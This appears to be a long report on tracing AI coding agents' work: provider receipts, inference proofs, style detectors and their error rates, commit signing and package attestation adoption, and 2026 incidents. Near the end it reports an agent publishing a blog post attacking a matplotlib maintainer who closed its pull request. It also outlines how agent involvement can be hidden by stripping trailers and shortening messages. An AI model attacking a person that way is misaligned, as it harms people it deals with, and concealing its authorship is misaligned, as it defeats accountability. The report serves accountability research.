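Even if Ana's employer could prove everything about its harness, the harness would still send text to a model by name and receive text back. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) observes that nothing in this exchange proves the advertised model answered. A company that resells access could quietly use a cheaper model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial API services in which 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed an identity check, though this doesn't show how often major providers substitute models. Recording the model's name is still worthwhile, because operators themselves sometimes switch models, as the operator of an agent that sent code to the plotting library matplotlib did.

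**Signed receipts** are the simplest remedy. Guan proposes that the provider hash the request and the reply and sign the two together. If the reply arrives in pieces, each piece extends a chain of hashes, so missing or altered pieces can be detected. Companies that pass requests along can add signed receipts for any changes they make. Guan has built a prototype, and the extra work is little more than hashing and signing.

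A receipt doesn't prove which weights (the numbers that make up a model) the provider used, or that the provider added no hidden instructions. Song dismisses receipts as statements "by the party whose cheating we want to detect", which is a good reason not to rely on them in a dispute over fraud. But when someone is investigating a faulty firewall rule, the provider usually has little reason to lie about its model, and a signed version number would be much better evidence than a name in the operator's settings. The provider would also find it hard to disown a false receipt later.

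According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic already signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls. The signatures let each provider recognise its own output when a customer sends it back. Outsiders can't check them, so the engineer whose service crashed would need the provider's help to do so.

**Statistical tests** need no cooperation from the provider. In *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, an auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts to a service and uses its own copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each reply is. The auditor then adjusts for differences that affect all the replies, such as the provider's randomness setting, and counts the replies that are still very surprising. Too many suggest that some requests went to another model.

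When a substitute answered one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and needed a few minutes of GPU time. The test did worst when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It never detected this substitute at one request in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time at one in four. A silent update may be even harder to detect, because it would affect every reply and the test is designed to discount differences that affect all of them.

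These tests also require the auditor to have the claimed model's weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that for closed models, a customer can only compare a service's replies with its past ones. That could reveal that something changed, but not which model was running. More importantly, a test describes a service only at the time of testing. If the engineer ran one a week after Ana's request, even a perfect score would be very weak evidence of which model had written Monday's commit.

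**Cryptographic proofs of inference** can show that a particular model produced a given reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without necessarily revealing them. It then runs the model and generates a proof that those weights produced this output from this input. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or rerunning the model.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November, a system of this kind that keeps the weights hidden. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. One H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.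 Per GPU, proving took between 72 and 94 times as long as running the model normally.

At its reported rate, FlashProve needs about nine seconds of GPU time for 1,000 tokens. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Customers can't buy FlashProve yet, and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reported that there were no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

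*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, identifies a limit of FlashProve that would matter for Ana's commit. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg's system checks every generated token, where the reply stopped and any random choices. On a model with 32 billion parameters, proving a 4,096-token request took 92.5 seconds, cost 6.4 cents and used 41 to 50 times the computing time of the request itself. If Monday's run had made 100 such requests, the proofs would have cost about $6.40. That seems affordable for a change to a payment system, though longer requests cost more to prove, and agents often send long ones.

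However, Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg calculates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the present version is suitable only for open models. Both systems' proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which behaves slightly differently from the original. With Sable, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The proofs would describe what customers received only if the provider served them the whole-number version.

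Song's design avoids this by checking random samples of the computation that the provider actually ran. Its commitment also covers hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each token, both of which an investigator would want. But the guarantee is much looser. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens and still pass. The test proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is far from ready for a large coding model.

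| Method | What it shows about Monday's replies | Closed models? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The provider's word for what it received and returned | Yes | Hashing and a signature |
| API-TAIL | Nothing directly, because it tests the service later | No | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 GPU-minutes per audit |
| FlashProve | The committed model chose the next token, by default | Yes | 72 to 94 times normal running, per GPU |
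| Sable | The committed model produced every token | Not safely | 41 to 50 times normal running |

A proof of inference also covers only the step from input to output. It could show that a committed model wrote the command to open the port after receiving the employer's edited instructions, if those instructions were part of the proved input. It couldn't show that the harness then ran the command, but the attested harness and the cloud log can provide evidence of that.

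### Why nobody can replay the run

Even with a complete and proven record of Monday's configuration, running the agent again would probably not reproduce the same commit. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and Sokolov notes that repeating the choices requires the exact state of the random-number generator. Even without randomness, the output can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Solberg explains that this order can vary with the software and with how many requests the server is handling together. A rounding difference that changes one token can change everything the model writes after it.

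By the time anyone investigates, the maintainers may have changed the library, a web page that the agent read may be gone, and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

An investigator can still learn a lot by running the agent many times with saved copies of what it read. If the agent opened the port in 30 of 100 runs under Friday's instructions and in none under Thursday's, that would be strong evidence that the edit to the instructions contributed to the fault. It wouldn't prove that the edit caused this particular change, but the platform team would know what to fix.

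The employer can also use the manifest without rerunning anything. Once it knows that the instructions with hash `c614…` are faulty, it can search for every run that loaded them and check what each one changed. Besides Ana's run, the search would find colleagues' runs with faults that nobody had noticed yet. Attestation makes the results more trustworthy, because a run that loaded the faulty instructions couldn't easily report the old hash and be left out.

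The search finds only exact matches. If the harness inserts today's date or the user's name into the instructions before hashing them, every run will have a different hash and the search will find nothing. The harness should therefore hash the fixed text and the inserted values separately.

### The trade-secret objection

Companies have good reasons not to publish their configurations. Providers invest heavily in model weights and built-in instructions, and an attacker might learn from an operator's instructions which checks the agent performs. The usual reply is that companies can publish a hash of the configuration instead. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposed system for auditing model services, the provider publishes a hash of its model, which ties the provider to one reference version without revealing the model.

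Publishing a hash instead of the text works well for instructions if the employer adds a long secret value, called a salt, before hashing. Without it, an outsider can hash likely guesses at a short or predictable text until one matches. If the employer uses the same salt every time, identical instructions still produce identical hashes, so the engineer whose service crashed could look for other public commits with the hash `c614…` without reading the instructions. The provider would need to hash its own parts with its own salt, because otherwise two customers running the same faulty built-in instructions would publish different hashes.

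Publishing hashes reveals whether two changes came from the same setup and when a company revised its setup. Being able to trace a fault seems worth this small disclosure, although a company may not want competitors to know how often it revises its agent.

A hash also doesn't help anyone understand what went wrong until its owner discloses the text it was computed from. If Ana's employer refuses, the investigator will know only which changes came from runs with the same instructions.

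## Can authorship be recovered when nothing was recorded?

A signature or an attestation helps only if somebody made one at the time. Many commits have neither, and agents' trailers are optional. An investigator can still guess who wrote such a commit from its style and content, which is called inferred attribution. Agents have recognisable habits, and three studies in 2026 trained software to detect them. The studies' headline scores range from excellent to poor, largely because they gave their detectors different tasks.

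Four measures are needed to compare them:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged changes that really are agents' work.
- **Recall** is the share of agents' changes that the detector flags.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.
- **AUC** is the chance that a random agent's change gets a higher score than a random person's. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

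### Telling five agents apart

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) tested whether software could tell which of five agents had written a pull request. Ghaleb took 33,580 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and reduced each one to 41 measurements, such as the length of the description and how evenly the changes were spread across files. A program that combines many small decision trees learned from four-fifths of the pull requests and then classified the rest. This was repeated with a different fifth held out each time, until every pull request had been tested once. The program's F1 score was 97.2%.

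That figure is weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex, one of the easiest agents to recognise, wrote 65% of them. Weighting the five agents equally would give about 89%. The program correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of the rest to Devin.

More importantly, the test included no pull requests written by people, and the program would have had to attribute any such request to an agent. Ghaleb recommended that maintainers use the method to flag undisclosed AI work, but the study had not tested it for that purpose.

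The study also left the agents' own labels in the text, which distorted some of its findings. It concluded that Codex stood out for long, multi-line commit messages. *AgenTag*, Ghaleb's follow-up in August, found that Codex writes very short ones, with a median of 35 characters. The number of lines had helped to identify Codex because Codex used so few. Trailers had also made other agents' messages look longer. The share of Copilot's commit messages with more than one line fell from 55% to 2% when trailers were removed.

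### Removing the labels and adding people

*AgenTag* used the same pull requests and added 6,618 that the dataset attributed to people. Before training, Ghaleb removed trailers, product links, template text and the products' names. This deleted the word "cursor" even where it meant a database cursor.

Most agents were still easy to tell apart, with the weighted F1 score for naming the agent falling only from 0.973 to 0.947. Some habits identify an agent unintentionally. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code was the exception, and its score fell from 0.717 to 0.446. The dataset had used trailers to identify Claude Code's pull requests, so the higher score mostly measured whether the software could detect those trailers.

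The detector distinguished agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 of 0.89 when given equal numbers of each. It scored 0.85 using only titles and descriptions, and that version scored 0.81 when Ghaleb tested it on repositories it had not trained on. These are good results, but agents don't write half of the pull requests in real repositories.

### What happens at the real share of agent commits

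*Agent or Human?*, published in October, measured the difference this makes. The study collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, including older commits for comparison. The main test used 2.7 million commits from June 2025 to August 2026, of which 5.9% had an agent's account or trailer marking them as agents' work. The researchers replaced Codex with Google's Jules because Codex's commits lack such markers. They then hid the markers and tested each detector on repositories it had not been trained on.

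The best detector on the full test set weighed the words in the commit message and the code. Its AUC was 0.859, so when shown one agent's commit and one person's, it would usually rank them correctly. To flag commits, however, it needs a cutoff score. At the cutoff the researchers had chosen beforehand, its recall was 0.497 and its precision only 0.332. In 10,000 commits, that works out as follows:

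| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| People's commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 49.7% of the 590 agent commits, or 293. Since those make up 33.2% of everything it flags, it must flag 883 commits, and 590 of them are people's. (It is a coincidence that this equals the number of agent commits.)

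The detector wrongly flags only 6.3% of people's commits, but these outnumber agents' commits 16 to 1. On 5,000 commits of each kind, the same detector would correctly flag 2,485 agent commits and wrongly flag about 314 human ones, a precision of 89%. Precision would be higher only because the mix is more even. To reach 90% precision at the real ratio with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 290 of people's commits, instead of one in 16.

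A high overall score can hide this problem. The detector's weighted F1 on the full test set was 0.919, but a program that labelled every commit as human would score about 0.912, because people wrote nearly all the commits.

Some of the 590 apparent mistakes may be agents' commits that never had a marker. In *AgenTag*'s data, 5% of the supposedly human pull requests contained explicit signs of AI help. Ghaleb read the 40 that the detector had rated most agent-like and found that 14 of them openly disclosed AI help. The true precision could be higher than 33%, but nobody knows by how much. Even if agents wrote half of the 590, people would still have written a third of the flagged commits.

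A more capable model doesn't fix this either. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to judge a sample of 4,000 commits, its AUC was about 0.80, and its precision at the real share would have been about 15%.

### Messages give agents away more than code does

In repositories where Claude Code works, its typical commit message is 73 words long, compared with 10 for a person's. The best detector in *Agent or Human?* had an AUC of 0.859 both with its full input and with only the commit messages. With only the code, its AUC fell to 0.716.

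Much of the remaining signal is the size of the change. A basic detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed had an AUC of 0.789, while the decision-tree detector, with 32 measurements, reached 0.792. The decision-tree detector could barely tell Claude Code from a person who writes long messages and makes large changes. Its AUC for Claude Code dropped from 0.786 to 0.543 when the researchers paired each Claude Code commit with a person's commit of similar size from the same repository, language and month.

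With human programmers, the style of the code is usually the better clue. *AgenTag* suggests that agents differ because their developers optimise them to write conventional code.

Detectors built for code may do better. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human-written files. Their detector compares how well the two versions predict each piece of a new file. When the cutoff was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, it found about 48% of files containing AI-written code. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.

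If 5.9% of files contained AI code and those rates held, about three-quarters of its flags would be correct, a far higher share than for the commit detectors. But the rates may not hold. Xu and colleagues had AI models write the test files, and the detector did much worse when a model had only completed or filled gaps in a person's file, which is closer to how an agent edits an existing project. Testing on older files also can't measure how often it would wrongly flag people's code today. According to *Agent or Human?*, commits labelled as human now have longer messages and change more lines per file than they did before AI assistants. Some of that may be undisclosed AI help, but if people's habits are changing too, testing on older code will make a detector look more reliable than it is.

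### New agents and changing habits

A detector in use will meet agents that were not in its training data. *Agent or Human?* simulated this by leaving one agent at a time out of the training data, along with every repository where it had worked. The word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.524, which is close to guessing. The decision-tree detector kept more of its ability to rank commits, with an AUC of 0.702, but at the cutoff that suited the other agents it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's 141,034 commits, or about 700. Results for Cursor, Devin and Jules were better, but they rest on far fewer commits.

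*AgenTag*'s AUC of 0.837 for unfamiliar agents doesn't contradict this, because it comes from a different task. The test measured whether software could distinguish a new agent's pull requests from those of four known agents, and it included none written by people. A maintainer usually wants to know whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

Familiar agents also change over time. *Agent or Human?* trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. For Copilot, its AUC was 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The AUC probably fell because fewer Copilot commits contained its standard template text for a while. The share of its messages with "Initial plan" lines, for instance, fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April before recovering. Anyone using this detector to track Copilot might have mistaken the change in wording for a fall in use.

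Retraining helps in some cases. When trained on data up to July 2026, the word-based detector had an AUC of 0.801 for Claude Code in August, compared with 0.631 when trained only on data from June 2025. More data brought no clear improvement for Copilot.

Code detectors can also fail outside the setting they were built for. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) tested two detectors on a different set of code from the one on which they had originally scored well. Both labelled nearly everything as AI-written, and because half the samples were, both were right exactly half the time. *AICD Bench* (2026), which collected 2 million samples from 77 code generators, likewise found that current methods perform poorly on code unlike their training data.

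### Removing or faking the style

A user who wants to hide an agent's involvement can switch off the trailer, then either edit the commit messages by hand or add a line to the project's instruction file telling the agent to keep them short and plain. *AgenTag* argues that a company would struggle to disguise its agent's style without making its messages less useful, but someone hiding one commit has little reason to care whether its message is useful.

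None of the three studies tested deliberate evasion, so nobody has measured how well it works. But in the comparison between commits of similar size, where message length and change size no longer helped, detection of Claude Code fell almost to chance. An agent told to keep its messages to ten words and split its work into small commits would therefore probably be very hard to detect.

A person could also easily make a bad change look like an agent's by writing a long message with a summary and bullet points, or by adding an "Initial plan" commit. Honest contributors may do the same unintentionally if their project's template asks for that format.

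### The open-tv accusation

The maintainer of open-tv, an open-source media player, used this kind of evidence to reject a pull request as probably AI-generated, which the contributor disputed. The pull request changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits had no agent's signature.

If the contributor was telling the truth, a large piece of work was rejected for a false reason, and hundreds of people publicly sided with the accusation. Nobody had an obvious way to disprove it, because ordinary typing leaves no record that outsiders can check. A detector would have helped little. Detectors tend to associate large changes with agents, so a high score might have added no new evidence to the suspicion people already had.

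Maintainers often act on this kind of suspicion. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output. In 117 cases the maintainer said only that the change looked AI-generated, and in another 439 the maintainer gave no reason. Only 13.9% of the contributors had disclosed AI use in advance.

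Only 4.1% of contributors protested, which Raskin and colleagues treat as some evidence that maintainers were usually right. That evidence is weak, because half of the rejected pull requests were closed within about six hours and a newcomer may give up rather than object. The study had no independent record of who wrote the code, so it can't show how many accusations were false.

Other maintainers in the study gave reasons that anyone could check, such as a failed build or missing evidence of testing. Open-tv's maintainer could have refused the 8,770 lines as too much to review. That reason would have been fair whoever wrote them, and it could have been given without anyone having to accuse the contributor of anything.

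### When a guess is good enough

A detector is useful for deciding what to look at first. In *Agent or Human?*, agents made 31.6% of the commits that the decision-tree detector ranked in the top 1%. A reviewer who read the top 100 of 10,000 commits would therefore find about 32 by agents, compared with about six in a random 100, but would still miss nearly all the agent commits. *AgenTag* similarly describes its results on unfamiliar agents as suited to "triage rather than adjudication".

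Researchers can also use a detector to estimate how much agents contribute, because they can correct for errors in a total without knowing which commits are wrong:

agent share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the 10,000 commits above, the detector flags 8.83%, its false-alarm rate is 6.27% and its recall is 49.7%, so the formula correctly estimates that agents made 5.9% of the commits. The formula works only while the detector's error rates stay the same. If the agents changed their templates and recall fell to 30%, a researcher still using the old rates would get 3.2%, even though the true share was still 5.9%. Researchers therefore need to remeasure the rates regularly on commits whose authorship they know.

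Scores like these are not good enough to justify blaming or punishing anyone. A project that banned people for flagged commits would be wrong about two commits in three, by the study's labels. Waiting until someone had several flagged commits would help less than it seems, because a person who naturally writes long messages will write them every time, and ten flags may all reflect the same habit.

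If the library's history in Ana's story had no labels, even a perfect detector could only identify Copilot as the author of the faulty commit. Copilot works for a huge number of organisations, and the commit's style doesn't reveal which one was responsible, what Ana asked for or which instructions were loaded that Monday. The engineer could use the detector's scores to decide which other unlabelled commits to test first for the same fault, but would have to find the fault by examining the code.

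## How many changes carry attribution that can be checked?

Most changes have no record of who made them that can be checked, so an investigator has to guess from style. In a collection of nearly 6 billion public commits, about one in six has a signature, and very few of the named authors have their own signing key. Between 2% and 7% of packages in four large registries have an attestation. Nobody has published a figure for proof of configuration.

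These rates cover changes by people and agents together. The rate for agents alone is harder to measure, because counting labels misses agents' unlabeled commits. *Agent or Human?* therefore recommends treating such counts as a lower bound on agents' work.

### Voluntary labels

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched 180 million repositories and found more than 320,000 labelled agent commits a month by April 2026. The results depend on whether one searches commits or pull requests. Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent but hardly appeared in commits, while searching only pull requests would have missed 79% of the projects with labelled Claude Code commits.

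An accurate count of attributed changes depends on knowing every form a label can take. *AgentTorrent* (2026) used hundreds of search patterns to collect 1.28 million commits that credit AI tools. Vendors' documentation supports only 17 of those patterns, and a search limited to documented formats would have missed about a quarter of the commits.

Other evidence suggests that agents work on many more projects than the labels show. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects had traces of coding agents in October 2025, though a handful of commits is enough for a project to count. A year later, *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) analysed agent instruction files from 5,998 of 22,854 popular repositories. An instruction file shows that a project's maintainers expect agents to work on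 it, but not which commits the agents made.

The true number of agent commits is known for very few projects. One is Lu and colleagues' mathematics library, where agents made every commit but only 28.4% of the commits were labeled.

In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) examined how developers mention AI in 14,300 commits from 7,393 GitHub repositories, dated 2023 to 2025. Of these commits, 95.2% mention an AI tool, but that share can't be applied to GitHub as a whole because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the tools' names. Only 29.5% explicitly credit a tool with generating the code or helping with it, and 1.0% acknowledge help more vaguely. Another 64.8% merely mention a tool, as in "Adding Copilot support".

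Kraishan interprets the gap between mentions and credit as developers managing how others see them. Some of it probably has a duller cause, since a person who adds Copilot support to a product may have written all the code. The differences between tools also point to something other than developers' candour:

| Tool | Commits that mention it | Share that explicitly credit it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3,740 | 80.5% |
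| ChatGPT | 1,480 | 12.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,834 | 9.0% |
| Cursor | 1,687 | 8.6% |
| Tabnine | 691 | 1.3% |

Claude Code adds a co-author trailer unless the user turns it off, whereas a developer who accepts a Copilot suggestion in an editor has to choose to mention it. The table therefore probably reflects product settings at least as much as developers' honesty.

Explicit credit rose erratically from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% of AI-related commits in late 2025, jumping from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September. GitHub's search returned at most 1,000 results for each term, so part of the jump may come from which commits it returned. Kraishan's description of the sample is also inconsistent, because the method was meant to keep only repositories with at least 100 stars, yet 92.8% of the commits come from repositories with fewer.

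Labels can be missing even where disclosure is compulsory. In *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution*, Parreira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) examined 203 repositories from three cohorts of a Cornell Tech prototyping course that required students to disclose any AI use. They found no agent trailers in 23,065 student commits. In the 2025 cohort, 66% of active repositories named an AI tool in a README, a text file that introduces a project, and 42% credited a tool with a specific piece of work.

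A commit without a trailer may still have been made by an agent. Commits per student rose from 31 in 2023 to 49 in 2025, perhaps because agents were committing under students' names or because AI helped students work faster. The commit history doesn't show which explanation is right. The study covers one course, so its percentages may not hold for professional developers.

### Signed commits

*Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) reports the largest count of signatures. It covers the 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research collection of public version-control history, and 17.59% of them had a signature. The collection goes back many years, so the rate for new commits may be quite different.

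Many of these signatures reveal little about the author. The key GitHub uses to sign edits and merges made on its website appears on commits by 30.4 million authors. Of the 62.6 million authors in the collection, half had platform-signed commits but no personal key, and only 0.74% had a personal key.

Mockus counted signatures without verifying them, and outsiders would struggle to verify many. In a random sample of 398 personal keys, a public key server had only 78, and 39 of those listed an email address that matched the author's.

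In *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, Sharma and Kancherla (2025) measured how often developers sign commits themselves, excluding commits made by bots or on GitHub's website. Across 60 popular repositories over five years, GitHub could verify signatures on only about 10% of the remaining commits. The rate was 28% for security projects and under 3% for machine learning. Each field had 15 repositories, so a single large project could shift these figures considerably.

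Neither study gives a separate rate for coding agents. Agents' commits may well be signed more often than people's, because Cursor's and GitHub's hosted agents sign automatically.

### Attestations on packages

The best figures for attestations come from package registries, where the build workflow usually signs the attestation through Sigstore with its workload identity. The attestation names the workflow and its repository.

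*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) checked the latest releases of packages on npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (Python), crates.io (Rust) and RubyGems (Ruby). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) sampled packages that release regularly. PyPI (2025) counted its own uploads for the year.

| Sample | Share with an attestation | Source |
|---|---|---|
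| Packages in four registries, latest release | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
| All uploads to PyPI in a year | 17% | PyPI |
| Random npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |

The figures are compatible. The first row weights all packages equally, including abandoned ones, while the second gives more weight to projects that upload often. The last two rows leave out packages with fewer than four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. The first row's figure is also slightly high, because Solarin and colleagues counted the publishing workflow records that crates.io keeps instead of signed attestations.

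For someone choosing software, the last row is probably the most relevant, since popular packages account for most of what people install. None of these figures measures how many projects reach a particular SLSA level, and there are no adoption figures for SLSA's newer source track, which covers commits. Sigstore is very rare on commits. The category that includes it makes up 0.02% of the signed commits in Mockus's collection, or about one in 26,000 of all commits.

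If the library in Ana's story published attestations, the engineer whose service crashed could trace the faulty release to the library's build workflow and usually to a commit. The attestation wouldn't mention the agent that wrote the code, because it describes how the volunteers built the package. To identify the agent, the engineer would still have to rely on the commit's label and signature.

Even the commit recorded in an attestation can be wrong. Solarin and colleagues found workflows that changed the source code before building the package, but the provenance recorded the commit that had started the workflow. This was 11 of the 185 causes they identified for mismatches between rebuilt and published packages.

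Rebuilding is a useful test because it doesn't rely on the project's own build system. For npm packages with provenance, Solarin and colleagues completed 72.4% of the rebuilds, and 73.2% of those matched the published package apart from harmless differences. An outsider could therefore confirm the contents of about 53% of packages with provenance, compared with about 27% of those without. Provenance itself explains little of this difference. When the researchers ignored the recorded commit and inferred it from other clues, the share they could confirm fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that publish provenance do better mostly because they build their packages more carefully.

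### Who checks an attestation?

There is no published figure for the share of installations that verify an attestation. The closest is Santos-Grueiro's count of 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on a related check in pnpm, a program for installing npm packages. The check, which pnpm introduced in November 2025, refuses a release that has weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. The count leaves out private projects, and the check tests only what kind of evidence a release has, not whether the evidence names the right publisher.

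More than a third of those repositories (37.1%) exempt at least some releases. Many exempt the same one, a security fix for semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week. A maintainer published the fix by hand and without provenance in July 2023. Some of semver's earlier releases had provenance, so pnpm treats the fix as a possible takeover. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the check on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of this release. By then 994 repositories had exempted it by name.

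The check also misses many attacks. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, all of which attackers had published with stolen credentials. The other 24 came from packages that had never published such evidence, so pnpm had nothing to compare them with. The attackers could have passed the check on 15 of the 17 by adding evidence, for example provenance from a repository they controlled. Comparing the publisher's identity would catch this, but someone would have to decide which identities to trust.

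### Proof of configuration

No study has measured how often an operator can prove which configuration an agent ran with. Systems for proving which model answered a request are still prototypes, and many operators may not keep even simpler records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, writes that to confirm a deployed agent is the documented one, an auditor would need a record of the run that identifies the model, the tool descriptions and each control, such as an approval step. These would have to match the versions in force at the time. Zhao notes that NIST's draft guidance on AI documentation covers only datasets and models, so an operator could follow it fully without producing such a record.

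Public descriptions of agents cover logging far more often than independent checking. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 46 research papers and 17 other documents. Of these, 37 clearly described activity records, but only four clearly described a validator independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose technically detailed sources, and companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. The figures therefore show what outsiders can learn from such documents, not what operators do.

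### What agents disclose about themselves

Agents also act through websites and online services, where commit labels can't identify them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented default for telling people that they were dealing with an AI. Seven published stable identifiers for their web traffic, consisting of a name sent with each request and a list of internet addresses. Six sent a name resembling the Chrome browser's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, which lets a website check where they came from.

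These counts give a little-used agent the same weight as a popular one. They also come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests of the agents. The index includes Claude Code but leaves out products meant only for coding, such as GitHub Copilot, so it is a poor guide to how agents label commits. In May 2026, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft proposal, still described the ways such software identifies itself to websites as inconsistent.

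Vendor and consultancy surveys are much weaker evidence. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies said they were at least experimenting with agents, but warn that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. The firms that publish these surveys often sell AI products or advice. Outsiders can't check the answers, "experimenting" may mean a single trial, and the result doesn't show whether anyone can trace what the agents did. PyPI also has an interest in reporting good numbers, but it counted uploads, and anyone can look up the attestations.

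### What moves adoption

Defaults seem to matter most. Projects that publish to PyPI through the standard GitHub workflow, using a workload identity instead of a stored password, get attestations automatically. Sigstore credits this default for rapid early adoption. Just over 5% of the top 360 projects were publishing attestations by the time the feature became generally available. Commit signing shows the same pattern. In Mockus's data, authors with only platform signatures outnumber those with a personal key by about 68 to one.

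Effort is the most likely reason that so few people sign for themselves. Sharma and Kancherla suggest that complicated setup and managing keys on several machines put developers off, though their data can't confirm this. Projects that generate provenance automatically also lose it when someone publishes by hand, as semver's maintainer did. Of 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples that had published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, 19 later published one without it.

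The evidence on stigma is mixed. Kraishan compared 311 pull requests that explicitly credited AI with 2,897 that only mentioned it. Those with explicit credit received 21% more comments, and the share of comments containing questions was 23% higher. Both effects were small, the number of formal reviews didn't differ significantly, and the tone of the comments was close to neutral in both groups. The question count is also rough, because a word such as "when" or "how" could be enough for a comment to be counted as a question.

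This comparison can't show how reviewers would have treated developers who didn't disclose their AI use because they expected a bad reception. In interviews, every group in the course's 2023 cohort said it had used generative AI, mostly beyond what it had disclosed. Projects can also discourage labels directly, as the kernel maintainer who strips them does.

People also seem to leave records where they expect someone to look. Students put their disclosures in their READMEs, which the course's teaching assistants used for grading, but their commits had no agent trailers. GitHub's verification badges had a weaker effect. Signing increased in the year after GitHub introduced them in 2021, then declined steadily. According to Sharma and Kancherla, users rarely visit the page where the badges appear.

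A check that blocks software is harder to ignore. In April 2026, the maintainers of uuid, another npm package, released a security fix for three older versions and published one by hand. pnpm's check blocked only that one. Five days later the maintainers released it again through their automated workflow, and pnpm accepted it. Santos-Grueiro doesn't establish that the block prompted the new release, but the timing suggests it may have.

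## How were agents traced in the incidents of 2026?

In five incidents that became public during 2026, people had to work out which AI agent had attacked a person or a computer system, and who was running it. Investigators relied on stolen credentials that turned up in two companies' records, transcripts of agent runs and, in one case, an anonymous confession. Nobody solved any of the incidents with a signature, an attestation or a delegation token.

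### The matplotlib agent

In February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to the plotting library matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

Shambaugh could see the account, its public activity and the blog. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated. The crab and lobster emoji on the account's profile suggested OpenClaw, a harness whose users decorate their agents this way. Many people run OpenClaw, so these clues did not identify who was running this agent.

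The timing of the account's activity was better evidence. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes reconstructing it from GitHub's data with a method a reader sent in. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the post eight hours into that stretch. No person works like that, so software must have been running the account most of that time.

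The log is much weaker evidence about who decided to write the post. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says the attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of that time. A single instruction from the operator would have left the same pattern. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, which can suggest where a person lives. But the account was often replying to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when American users were awake.

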